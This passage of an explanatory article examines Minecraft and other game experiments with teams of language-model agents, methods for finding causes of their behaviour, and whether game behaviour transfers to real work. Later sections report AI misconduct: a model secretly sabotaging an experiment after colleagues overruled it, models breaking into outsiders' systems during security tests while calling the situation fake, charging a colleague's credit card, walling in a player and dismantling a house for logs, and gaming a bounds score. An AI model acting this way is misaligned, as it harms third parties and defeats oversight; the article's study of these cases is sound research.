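| Remove the directory and give everyone one public chat | Any leadership goes to an early or persuasive speaker |
| Stop monsters from appearing, but keep hunger | Agents continue to explore and build |
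| State in the prompt that death costs only equipment | Fewer agents retreat after the first night |
| Prevent Ada's order to wait in shelters from reaching anyone | Food lasts longer |
| Let only the intended recipient pick up thrown food | No ban on throwing |
| Run all fifty agents on another model | The pattern changes if it belongs to GPT-6.1 Sol |

The third test wouldn't work on Peaceful difficulty, where the hunger bar refills by itself and there would be no shortage to observe. Shuffling the directory would probably be the quickest test. Most of the first messages went out almost at once, so an experimenter could stop each run after a few minutes and repeat it dozens of times.

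A shuffled directory might also change what happened later. One order from Ada could stop expeditions throughout the colony, so the hierarchy may have spread a caution that only some agents shared. Without her, part of the colony might have hidden while others went to the river and came back with fish. Testing this would require several full three-hour runs with and without the shuffle, because Civ50 is a single run with one model.

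### Ten against ten in Bed Wars

For the competitive experiments, the researchers put GPT-6.1 Sol against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They began with Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which each team defends its own bed and tries to break the other's. Players who die come back only while their team's bed is standing.

Ten agents played on each side. GPT won six of the nine games and Claude won three. The researchers found GPT's strategies "much more aggressive and elaborate", while Claude concentrated on defence. According to Xataka, the Claude agents wrote to one another more formally, while the GPT agents used very abbreviated commands and wrote scripts that dismantled important parts of the enemy's position.

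At some point a fault in the agents' tools stopped them from breaking blocks. The GPT agents worked out what was wrong and told their teammates how to get around it. Several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible.

This fault could explain much of the difference in style. A team wins Bed Wars by breaking a bed, and usually has to break the blocks around it first. Agents that wrongly believe they can't break anything have little reason to attack, so it makes sense for them to defend their own bed, and some of Claude's apparent caution may have come from this mistake about a tool. Tom's Hardware doesn't say how many of the nine games the fault affected. The researchers' description of the Claude agents' style would be much more convincing if the agents were just as defensive in games without the fault.

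The ten agents on a team are also not ten independent tests of a model. Once one GPT agent had found a workaround and posted it, the other nine could use it even if they were poor at finding faults. If a Claude agent posted early on that breaking was impossible, its teammates may have stopped trying. The episode shows that one team shared a solution, but the difference between the models could be due only to which agent happened to post first.

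Speed is another possible cause. The game continues while a model is thinking, so a team that writes short messages and leaves the rest to scripts can act more often. Bed Wars rewards attacking before the other side has covered its bed, so a slower team would end up defending whether or not its model tends to play defensively.

### Fifty against fifty in Mindustry

The researchers then moved to Mindustry, with 50 agents on each side. Mindustry is a separate game in which players build factories, supply defensive towers and fight other armies, so the contest's result is not evidence about Minecraft. Ámbito and the Russian report *50 ИИ-агентов попытались построить цивилизацию в Minecraft, но увязли в бюрократии* describe this correctly, but Tom's Hardware places the contest inside Minecraft, and Xataka says Civ50 itself took place in both games.

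The GPT agents won six of the seven matches. They divided up the tasks and worked on shared objectives, which the researchers compared to a hive. The Claude agents had a single leader but approved strategies through a system of proposals. The researchers concluded that the hive was better for winning at Mindustry. This is plausible because a team that has to approve a plan will react more slowly to an attack, but the models also differed in other ways. Swapping the two teams' ways of organising would show how much the organisation contributed.

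The GPT agents also behaved very differently in Mindustry than in Civ50, where agents running the same model had one leader, asked for permission and left fertiliser to a single operator. The number of agents was the same in both, so the game, the goal and the tools must have influenced how they organised themselves. Bureaucracy can't be a fixed trait of GPT-6.1 Sol if it disappeared when the agents had an enemy to fight.

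### Do the results describe the models?

The scores are weak evidence of which model is better at Bed Wars. If the teams were equally good, one or the other would still win at least six of nine games about half the time, and a seven-game series would end 6–1 or more extreme one time in eight. These figures assume that the games were independent. If agents carried notes or faulty beliefs from one match to the next, the scores would be even weaker evidence.

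If GPT would win two-thirds of Bed Wars games in the long run, researchers would need about 70 games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that advantage by the usual statistical standard. Nine games are enough to find software faults and collect examples of strategies worth counting later.

Showing that two models play in different styles can take fewer games than showing that one is more skilled. If Claude agents kept eight of ten players at home in all nine games and GPT agents never kept more than three, the difference in style would be clear, whoever won. The press reports describe the teams' styles only in general terms and give no such counts. The researchers could get these counts from the characters' positions, which don't depend on how anyone interprets the chat.

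Some of this pattern also appears in another game. Jacky Liang of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many language models, had 11 models fight each other over 30 matches. According to Root.cz's *Battle Royale AI modelov*, GPT 5.4 eliminated the most opponents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried hardest to arrange truces. These were earlier models in a simple two-dimensional game, so the similarity suggests that the GPT and Claude families may tend towards different styles. But aggression was less useful there: GPT 5.4 won only two matches. Grok 4.1 won the most, and the passive DeepSeek V4 Flash won none.

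The winner varies even more from one contest to the next. In LLM Skirmish, models write programs that play one-against-one strategy games, and Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 matches, ahead of GPT 5.2. The task resembles Mindustry more than Bed Wars, but the ranking is the reverse of Mindustry's. In a Mortal Kombat II tournament that paused the game until both models had answered, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.2 Astra six games to none, according to Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026).

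The opposite of the block-breaking story happened when AI Digest, which runs the AI Village, again let its agents choose games. GPT-5.1 spent four days following the walls on the first level of the dungeon game Hack, looking for the stairs down, and never found them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 quickly moved to games that suited them better. From this week alone, an observer would have called Claude flexible and GPT prone to getting stuck. Whether persisting or giving up looks good depends on whether the obstacle has a way around it.

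A competition designed for measurement can remove some of these uncertainties. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has teams of language-model agents compete in real time in Minecraft over several rounds, and it includes opponents that follow fixed rules. Such an opponent gives every model the same test, whereas in Bed Wars a stronger attack by GPT and a weaker defence by Claude would produce the same score. The repeated rounds let researchers see whether a team adapts to its opponent's earlier play.

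Schipper and colleagues also built their own agent system, TactiCrafter. Its agents agree on tactics in ordinary language, learn which steps in the game depend on which others, and adjust to the opposing team. It did better than the baseline systems and improved by playing against itself. This result is more about how a system organises its agents than about the character of a model family. A team's apparent style can change when its scaffold lets it agree on tactics or learn from a defeat.

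Ranking models can require many games. *Agent Island* had 49 models compete in 999 games of cooperation, conflict and persuasion, each with a single winner. It used a statistical model to estimate each player's skill, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from the order in which players finished. GPT-5.5 was clearly first, with an average skill estimate of 5.64, compared with 3.10 for GPT-5.2 in second place. The ranking measures skill at only one game. The top two models came from the same company but had very different scores, so knowing a model's family is a poor substitute for knowing the exact model.

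A better version of the Bed Wars contest would have a working block-breaking tool. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 would each play the same scripted team dozens of times, with the game paused while they think. If the Claude agents still stayed by their own bed when they knew they could break the enemy's, their defensiveness would look much more like a tendency of the model.

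## How to measure unspecified behaviour and find its cause

Like the Bed Wars results, most observations of unspecified behaviour in Minecraft have several possible explanations. A surprising action can come from the instruction, the scaffold, the game's rules, the model's training text or chance. Experimenters can test for all five, but in the Minecraft studies so far they have mostly tested for one or two.

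### Five sources and a test for each

Suppose an agent told to keep a storehouse secure is seen sealing the door with stone one evening, which nobody asked it to do. It may have done so because of the word "secure" in its instructions, or the scaffold may have a reflex that places blocks at dusk. Zombies can break wooden doors on Hard difficulty, so sealing the door may be a sensible response to the game. The agent may also be copying the many guides that advise players to block their doors at night. Or it may rarely do this, and the observer happened to see one of the few times it did.

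| Possible source | Test | Result that would point to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Reword the prompt | Sealing stops when "keep secure" becomes "look after" |
| Scaffold | Run a scripted or random character in the same scaffold | The character seals the door without a language model |
| Game's rules | Switch to Easy, where zombies can't break doors | Sealing stops once the agent knows about the change |
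| Training text | Give zombies, doors and stone invented names | Sealing stops although the dangers are the same |
| Chance | Repeat the run without changes | Sealing appears in only a few runs |

Some rewordings should keep the prompt's meaning the same, because layout can matter as much as content. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Every prompt described a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when a bulleted list replaced a paragraph of prose. Layout changed the cooperation rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so testing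 DeepSeek alone would have missed the effect.

A scripted character shows what the reflexes and the route planner do without the model, and could help determine whether the model or this other code caused the window-breaking on janus's server. A random agent, which picks from the same commands as the model, shows how often a pattern appears by chance, but it is of limited use in Minecraft because it may die before the first evening. Researchers can also restore a saved world and replay the model's recorded commands without the one that seems to have caused a behaviour, such as sealing a door. If the character still seals the door, that command didn't cause it.

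Changing the game's rules can help show why an agent does something only if the agent knows about the change. An agent that keeps sealing the door on Easy difficulty may not know that zombies can't break in. The experimenter should run one version in which the prompt explains the change and another in which the agent has to discover it.

Models have known a lot about Minecraft for years. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and found that it named the right ingredients for 66 per cent of items, and for 81 per cent of those involved in making tools. To separate this knowledge from reasoning, *ADAM* (2024) changed the game's crafting recipes so that GPT models could no longer rely on what they had learned. However, a model tested this way has still learned the original recipes, which are now wrong, and may keep trying them.

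Changing the recipes doesn't remove the influence of stories about mayors, guards and besieged villages, so a test of social behaviour would have to rename the people and buildings too. The prompt would then need to explain what the invented monsters do, and that explanation could draw the agent's attention to the door. Agents in the comparison runs should therefore get the same explanation with the ordinary names.

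The sources can also combine. Suppose the agent seals the door only when both the prompt contains "secure" and zombies can break in. Removing either condition stops the behaviour, so whichever one is tested may seem to be the whole cause. No percentage of the behaviour can sensibly be attributed to the prompt, but the experimenter can run all four combinations of the two conditions and report what happens in each.

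### What a few runs can show

If a behaviour appears in the only run, its true rate could be as low as 2.5 per cent, the lower end of the exact two-sided 95 per cent interval. When a behaviour appears in all of *n* runs, the lower end is 0.025^(1/*n*), which rises slowly as *n* increases.

| Runs with the behaviour | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5–100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
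| 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| 30 of 30 | 88–100% |
| 0 of 5 | 0–52% |

These intervals assume that the experimenter would have reported the runs whatever happened, which is not true of anecdotes. If a thousand people each play one session with an agent and only the person whose agent did something odd posts about it, the true rate may be 0.1 per cent, well below the interval in the first row.

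A few runs can be enough to compare two conditions if the difference is extreme. Andrzejewski's diamond agent succeeded in none of its five initial runs and all five of its final ones. If his changes had made no difference, any five of the ten runs would have been equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 252 ways to pick five runs out of ten, and only two of them put all the successes in the same group, so Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 2/252, or about 0.008.

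That result makes chance an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but it doesn't show whether the revised prompt or the second model was responsible. Andrzejewski could have found out by running the old and new prompts with and without the second model. Five runs of each combination would have taken 20 runs, and he already had ten of them.

Rare behaviour takes many more sessions to observe. If an agent walls in a player in 5 per cent of sessions, an experimenter needs 59 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With only 20 sessions, the experimenter would miss it 36 per cent of the time.

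A large population doesn't make up for having only one run, because agents that read each other's messages aren't independent. A standard formula for the effective number of observations is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between agents in the same run. With a correlation of 0.1, fifty agents provide as much information as eight or nine independent ones. At 0.5 they are worth about two. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each run as a single observation and making 30 runs per condition.

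Unspecified behaviour is also hard to measure because researchers often notice it first and analyse it afterwards. If someone compares two models on twenty behaviours, and each comparison is independent and has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The remedy is to use the first runs to find interesting behaviour, write down exactly what counts as an instance, and then count instances in new runs.

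### Reading the logs

A long run can produce thousands of actions and messages, far more than most researchers will read closely. They can search for keywords, have people or a language model label the events, or put an observer agent in the run.

Keyword searches are easy to run, and anyone can repeat them. But they only count mentions, so Altera's search for pasta words couldn't distinguish believers from critics. They also miss anything an agent does without writing about it, such as pulling down a fence. The server's record of block changes is a better source for measuring damage, if it includes who placed each block. A researcher can then list every block that an agent broke and someone else had placed.

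Human readers understand context, but their expectations affect what they find. A reader who knows that Ada became the leader of Civ50 may see deference in an ordinary message to her. Two people should therefore label the same sample without knowing which condition it came from, and the researcher should report how often they agree beyond chance. Suppose each of them labels 10 of 100 actions as unspecified, and they agree on 90 actions overall. That sounds impressive, but two people who each labelled a random tenth of the actions would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

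κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 0 when two readers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, so 0.44 is mediocre. Here the two readers would have agreed on only five unspecified actions.

A language model can read the entire log, but its verdicts may depend on how its instructions are worded, and it may accept an agent's plausible excuse. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, criticise researchers who use one model to judge how realistic another is. Some researchers defend the practice by saying that models judge as well as people do. Larooij and Törnberg reply that people are poor judges themselves, because they are bad at recognising machine-written text.

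Even an accurate model judge can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the judge detects 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag nine harmful actions and about a hundred harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags will be wrong. A person has to check the flagged actions and a sample of the unflagged ones before anyone publishes the count.

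An observer agent inside the run, like the one that watched the Gemini team, can check evidence before it disappears. If a player claims to have filled a chest, the observer can look in the chest. But the observer may affect the run if players can read its reports or if it repairs their tools. An observer that runs on the same model as the players may also make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure how much an observer misses by planting known violations in a practice run and counting how many it reports.

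Researchers should keep the raw record whichever method they use, so that others can apply a different method to the same run, which they can't do with only a summary. Akkil and colleagues, for example, logged every action, line of dialogue, memory entry, vote and tool call in their simulated towns.

### A formal measure of group emergence

Even accurate counts of what each agent did don't show whether the group had any organisation beyond its members' separate habits. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for such organisation with a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react to "too high" in the same way, the total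 swings too low and then back again, so the group does better when its members react differently.

The main calculation goes as follows.

1. Subtract an equal share of the target from each agent's guess. If the target is 200, each of the ten agents has a share of 20, and an agent that guesses 26 has a deviation of +6.
2. Add up the deviations to get the group's error for that round.
3. Sort each agent's deviations, and the group's errors, into "high" and "low".
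4. Calculate how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next.
5. Subtract how well each agent's own deviation predicts the group's next error.

As a formula, this is

S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1)

V_t is the group's error in round t, and X_k,t is the deviation of agent k in that round. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means the group's state predicts its future better than the members' states do when each is considered separately. Synergy is information available only from several members together.

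An invented example shows how that can happen. Two guards each stand at the east or west gate. On odd days they stand at the same gate, on even days at different gates, and otherwise their positions are random. Knowing where one guard is today doesn't help predict whether the two will be together tomorrow, but knowing where both are is enough to predict it with certainty. If V is whether the guards are together, S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

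A negative score doesn't rule out emergence, because a well-coordinated group can also have one. Suppose the guards always stand together and change gates every day, and V is now the gate they occupy. Either guard's position is enough to predict tomorrow's gate, so the calculation subtracts the same information twice, and S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Riedl checks whether a positive score could be an accident by shuffling the data and repeating the calculation. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves its own habits but breaks its coordination with the others. The real data have to score higher than the shuffled data to pass this check.

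Short runs make unrelated agents look coordinated. Another of Riedl's tests measures how well the current states of two agents predict the next states of both. Even if each state is only "high" or "low", there are 16 combinations of current and next states. A game that ends after 15 rounds can't include them all, and the gaps inflate the estimate. Riedl applies several statistical corrections, which reduce the problem but can't replace the missing data.

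In the main experiment, 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents played under each of three prompts. One contained only the rules, another also gave every agent a personality, and the last added an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl found signs of synergy under all three, but no significant difference in how often the groups succeeded. The combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only with the last prompt. Neither synergy nor shared information was associated with success by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

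Only about 3.5 per cent of the individual groups passed the main test at the usual 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance. The combined result was still highly significant, which can happen if many groups lean slightly in the same direction. The test can therefore detect a tendency across hundreds of groups but gives little information about any one of them, so it would be a poor way to decide whether the single Civ50 colony was organised.

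*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. This would make claims from different studies easier to compare and to refute. However, the paper acknowledges that several competing formulas exist for separating shared from synergistic information, and none is best in every case. The complete calculation also becomes impractical with six or more agents, so researchers have to use shortcuts such as examining pairs.

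To apply the measure to a Minecraft village, a researcher would have to choose a group signal. The group's error is an obvious choice in the guessing game, but a village offers many possible signals, such as food stocks, walls and torches, and the researcher could try one after another until the score came out positive. The formula also doesn't include the prompt, so the two guards would still score one bit if somebody had ordered them to alternate. Showing that a pattern is emergent in the narrow sense therefore requires both a measure like Riedl's and a check of the instructions.

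### The debate over validating simulated societies

Some researchers also want to use groups of agents to learn about people, but they disagree about what evidence this requires. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such simulations, including Project Sid and AgentVerse. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective judgement as evidence of realism, and 15 of those 22 had no other evidence. Most of the studies relied on a single run. Larooij and Törnberg write that Altera merely observed its system and claimed that it matched human behaviour. This is a little harsh, because Altera's ablations did test why its agents divided the work, although they couldn't show that human villagers divide work for the same reason.

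Larooij and Törnberg also doubt that language models are suitable for explaining society. Older simulations often used a few simple rules that a reader could follow. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, anyone can trace how the households' preferences produce divided neighbourhoods. With a language model, the mechanism behind each decision is hidden in its weights, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) also points out. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) adds that researchers often treat a believable agent as evidence that the whole simulation is valid.

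Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They argue that the known problems, such as stereotyped answers and a tendency to please the user, can be solved, and that simulations are already good enough for pilot studies and exploring ideas. In the largest test they cite, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments on Americans, scoring 91 per cent on an adjusted measure of correlation, compared with 84 per cent for laypeople. In another test, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each transcript. The agents predicted people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

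The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they examine mostly different evidence. Anthis and colleagues emphasise successes in predicting how people respond to a survey or an experiment. Larooij and Törnberg included only studies in which agents interact, and left out those that only generate survey answers. A model could predict each villager's answers well and still mispredict how the village behaves as a whole, because small errors can build up as agents respond to one another.

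Lack of variety is one such error. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which players pick a number from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for picking exactly one less than their opponent. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies that measured variation also found less of it in agents than in people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) concludes that researchers should limit their claims accordingly.

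Ye and colleagues propose a workable compromise, matching the amount of testing to the strength of the claim. A simulation used only to suggest a hypothesis needs a few checks, one used to explain a social process needs more, and one used to inform policy needs the most. They accept that every scientific method is sensitive to arbitrary choices, but argue that other fields have developed standard ways to deal with this. To limit the testing, they suggest concentrating on the choices most likely to affect the claim.

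They also distinguish changes to the situation from changes to its presentation. For example, if Minecraft agents stop forming a government when there are no monsters, the claim that they form governments applies only to dangerous worlds. If they stop when the prompt uses a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the government may be a product of the prompt.

Much of this debate doesn't affect the study of unspecified behaviour, because an agent's behaviour can matter even if the agent doesn't resemble a person. A researcher can investigate why an agent sealed a door without data on what people would do. The criticism of single runs still applies in full.

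### Minecraft as a test of alignment

Yonatan Cale has proposed using Minecraft to test alignment, or whether an AI system does what people actually want. He was thinking of the agents that took apart a tree house for its wood and walled in a player for safety. Unlike chess, where playing well just means winning, Minecraft has no clear aim, so a highly skilled agent can still ruin the game for everyone else.

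In Cale's experiment, developers would train an agent on objective tasks, such as filling a chest with gold. They would also apply an alignment technique, such as training on people's ratings of its answers. This alignment training could not include any examples from Minecraft, because the aim is to find out whether the agent can apply human values in a setting where nobody has taught it to. The agent would then join a server with human players, and the experimenters would see whether the game was still fun.

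Others objected that models have read plenty about good and bad manners in Minecraft, so the setting isn't really new to them. One reply was that failure would still be informative, since an agent that behaves badly in a familiar setting will probably do worse in a strange one. A pass would prove less. Another objection was that models know Minecraft is a game, where some players accept pranks. Cale answered that he had an AI assistant in mind, and that he would be surprised if an AI company argued that a badly behaved player was more fun.

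The participants disagreed mainly about what to measure. One suggested scoring agents on whether they stayed within set bounds, kept villagers safe, respected property and explained their actions truthfully. Cale thought that staying within bounds was just another game rule, like avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man, and that a scaffold could enforce it by checking every move. He wanted to know whether the agent understood the spirit of a request. The other participant replied that keeping a model within bounds resembles much of the practical work on AI safety, such as stopping models from giving out drug recipes.

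Bounds are easier to score, but a poorly chosen score is easy to game. Suppose the score is the percentage of changed blocks that lie inside the boundary. An agent that breaks ten blocks of a neighbour's wall and places ten blocks inside scores 50 per cent. If it then places another 980 blocks of dirt inside, it scores 99 per cent without repairing the wall. Counting the damaged blocks outside the boundary prevents this, but an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score, so the experimenter also has to record whether the agent finished its task. An agent could also cause damage outside by pouring lava inside the boundary and letting it flow out.

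If the scaffold blocks every illegal move, as Cale suggested, a record with no illegal moves shows only that the scaffold works. The experimenter would have to log the blocked attempts to learn anything about the model.

An experimenter could test whether an agent follows the spirit of a request by setting tasks in which the easiest literal solution harms somebody. For example, a player asks for sixteen logs, and the nearest ones are in a neighbour's house. The experimenter would record whether the player got the logs and whether the house was left intact. An agent could pass by never touching logs that a player had placed, so some trials should include an old shed whose owner wants it removed. It could also pass by asking permission for every block, so the experimenter should also count how often it interrupts the player.

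Player ratings would capture things that block counts miss, but an agent could earn good ratings through charm. For example, it could demolish a house and still get a good rating by apologising and giving the owner a diamond. The participant who defended bounds also suggested measuring how many choices an agent leaves open to the other players. Sonnet's moving cage would rightly score badly on this measure. But an agent could raise its score by giving server commands to everyone, even to players who want to destroy the village.

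Human volunteers given the same text as the agent, with block names and coordinates but no picture, would make a useful comparison. If they also take logs from the house, the agent's mistake probably comes from what the scaffold lets it perceive. If they ask whose house it is and the agent doesn't, the model is more likely to be the cause.

### A reporting checklist

A report of unspecified behaviour in Minecraft should include:

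- the exact model, all the text it received, and the versions and settings of the scaffold, including reflexes, route planner and permissions
- the game's difficulty, the world and any changes to the rules
- the definition of the behaviour, and whether the researchers wrote it before or after seeing the runs they counted
- the number of runs, including uneventful and failed ones, with an interval for the rate
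- everything that differed between the conditions compared
- what happened with reworded prompts, with a scripted or random character, and with unfamiliar names or rules, or a statement that nobody tried these
- how the researchers read the logs, and how often that method was wrong on a sample that people had checked
- for claims about a group, the signal they chose, when they chose it, and how the result compared with shuffled data
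- for any score, whether the agent completed its task and the cheapest way the researchers found to cheat
- the raw logs and saved copies of the world

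## What behaviour in a game says about agents outside it

Many people who read about the moving cage or the fertiliser operator want to know whether the agent would do anything similar in a company's software. A report that covered everything on this checklist wouldn't establish that, though it would show what the agent did in Minecraft and probably why.

### The case for transfer

The strongest version of the argument is that very little changes when an agent leaves the game. Faldor and colleagues ran the Gemini team on a coding agent also used for software work, with the same tools and general instructions. In both settings, the agent writes and runs programs until the task is done. A model that announces "I have the blaze powder!" before checking its inventory will probably also report too early that a software update succeeded. Likewise, an agent under pressure to finish has little reason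 to check who owns a wall in the game or a file outside it.

Faldor and colleagues make the narrower claim that complex software and business tasks demand the "same long-horizon coding and multi-agent coordination" as the dragon run. This is plausible, although they didn't run a software project for comparison. It is also a claim about ability. A team that can keep to a plan for 27 hours in Minecraft may be able to do the same in office work without being as careless as it was about losing equipment in the game.

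The Civ50 researchers wrote that the colony's bureaucracy "felt similar to patterns seen while working with coding agents", according to Tom's Hardware. In Berliner Zeitung's fuller version, coding agents also fixate on one step or role and become overcautious as soon as something looks risky. The impression is some evidence if the researchers use such agents regularly, but they offer no counts. Most people would also see similarities between a colony that exchanges 5,900 messages and somewhere they have worked, and Berliner Zeitung's own headline compares the colony to Germany.

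### The case against

Breaking blocks is a normal part of playing Minecraft, so an agent that takes a wall apart is doing something ordinary, unlike one that deletes a customer's records. Dying also has little consequence in the game because players respawn, so the Gemini agents' 605 deaths don't show that they would be careless with something they couldn't get back.

Models also respond to the kind of story their context resembles. A model could draw on Minecraft stories in the game and on code reviews and bug reports at work, though the phrase "sole fertilizer operator" sounds more like workplace language than a Minecraft story.

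These objections are mostly reasons to expect agents to behave better at work than in the game. Another objection is that a model may act differently when it recognises a test, so it could behave better or worse in a game than outside it.

### How often models suspect a test

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 12 models wrote that a scenario might be a test. In the scenario, set in a fictional AI laboratory, each model worked as a research agent whose colleagues went ahead with an experiment after it had objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in five of 20, and no other model did so in more than two.

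Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the only model that regularly sabotaged the experiment in secret. It did so in 11 runs, and in eight more it interfered but told the team. Its suspicion doesn't explain the sabotage well, because it secretly sabotaged seven of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and four of the eight runs where it didn't. But with so few runs, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed, and the counts leave out any suspicion the model didn't voice.

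Anthropic found a much closer link between describing a situation as fake and doing harm in a simulated security exercise that had no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

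This seems to be good evidence that models behave worse when they think nothing is at stake, but the belief could also follow from the behaviour. A model that is already set on a harmful step may justify it by concluding that the step is harmless. The models were also right that they were in a simulation. On Masumori and Ikegami's grid, by contrast, GPT-4o attacked less often when its prompt described the world as a simulation game.

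An agent in Minecraft can usually tell from the prompt or the block names that it is in a game. It may still misjudge what is real about the game. janus and the other players, for instance, were real people who had to climb out of the holes Sonnet made.

### Four intrusions on the real internet

In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. It was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, which involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours.

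Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new software. An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the target down on schedule. The model went looking for it and broke into a stranger's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the quit command didn't work, and it eventually broke into somebody else's machine.

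In July, Anthropic first described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. In its fuller assessment, it identified two problems, biased reasoning (interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (continuing with a task even when this could do harm).

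Anthropic measured the bias by showing each result that Mythos 5 had received to a fresh copy of the model, without the history of the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the real internet, but rarely did so while working on the task.

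Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run after editing what it had just seen. In one test, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of restarts, and in about 88 per cent when the signs of a real system were stronger. It went ahead about 45 per cent of the time in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet always stopped it from continuing by the same route, and in 22 per cent of those restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

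The other models responded to different interventions. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the model's activity against the company from about 69 to 23 per cent of restarts, and a stronger note from the operator ended it. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could stop without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. It may therefore have persisted partly because it had no acceptable way to quit.

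All of this is a developer's account of its own models, and it relies heavily on other language models to classify what the agents wrote. METR, which evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The models stuck to the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that they coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

### Which problem also appears in Minecraft

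Recklessness outside the game closely resembles what players saw in Minecraft. Sonnet took apart a house because its command was for logs and the house contained some. Opus 4.7 attacked a company because it was looking for a name and could reach a site that had it. Both agents treated access to something as permission to use it. The main difference is that Sonnet may not have known the logs belonged to a house, while Opus 4.7 described the accounts it was reading as those of real users.

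No published Minecraft episode shows biased reasoning nearly as clearly. The Claude agents in Bed Wars wrongly decided that they couldn't break blocks, but that belief gave them a reason to stop rather than an excuse to continue, as biased reasoning would. Sonnet may have ignored janus's attempts to escape from the cage, or its program may never have reported them.

An experimenter could still use Minecraft to test for this bias. They could tell an agent that a village is an abandoned film set and ask it for two hundred logs. While working, the agent would find fresh bread, a slept-in bed and eventually a chat message from someone asking who had taken the roof off a house. The experimenter would then show each clue to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether anyone lived there. If the copies usually said yes and the working agent kept finding reasons to say no, the agent would have shown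 the bias in a game.

This would be worth doing even if the agent regarded everything in Minecraft as make-believe. During its training on simulated computer tasks, Mythos 5 occasionally excused bad behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. In one case it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) "anyway". Anthropic suggests that so much training in simulations may incline models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, a model could also use "it's only a game" to excuse bad behaviour in real work. But such episodes made up only about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training and became rarer as it progressed, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause of the later behaviour.

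### Three agents on one machine

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that came into conflict without being told to. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own computer and access to a fourth, which ran a Python program. Each copy had instructions to rewrite that program in a different language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

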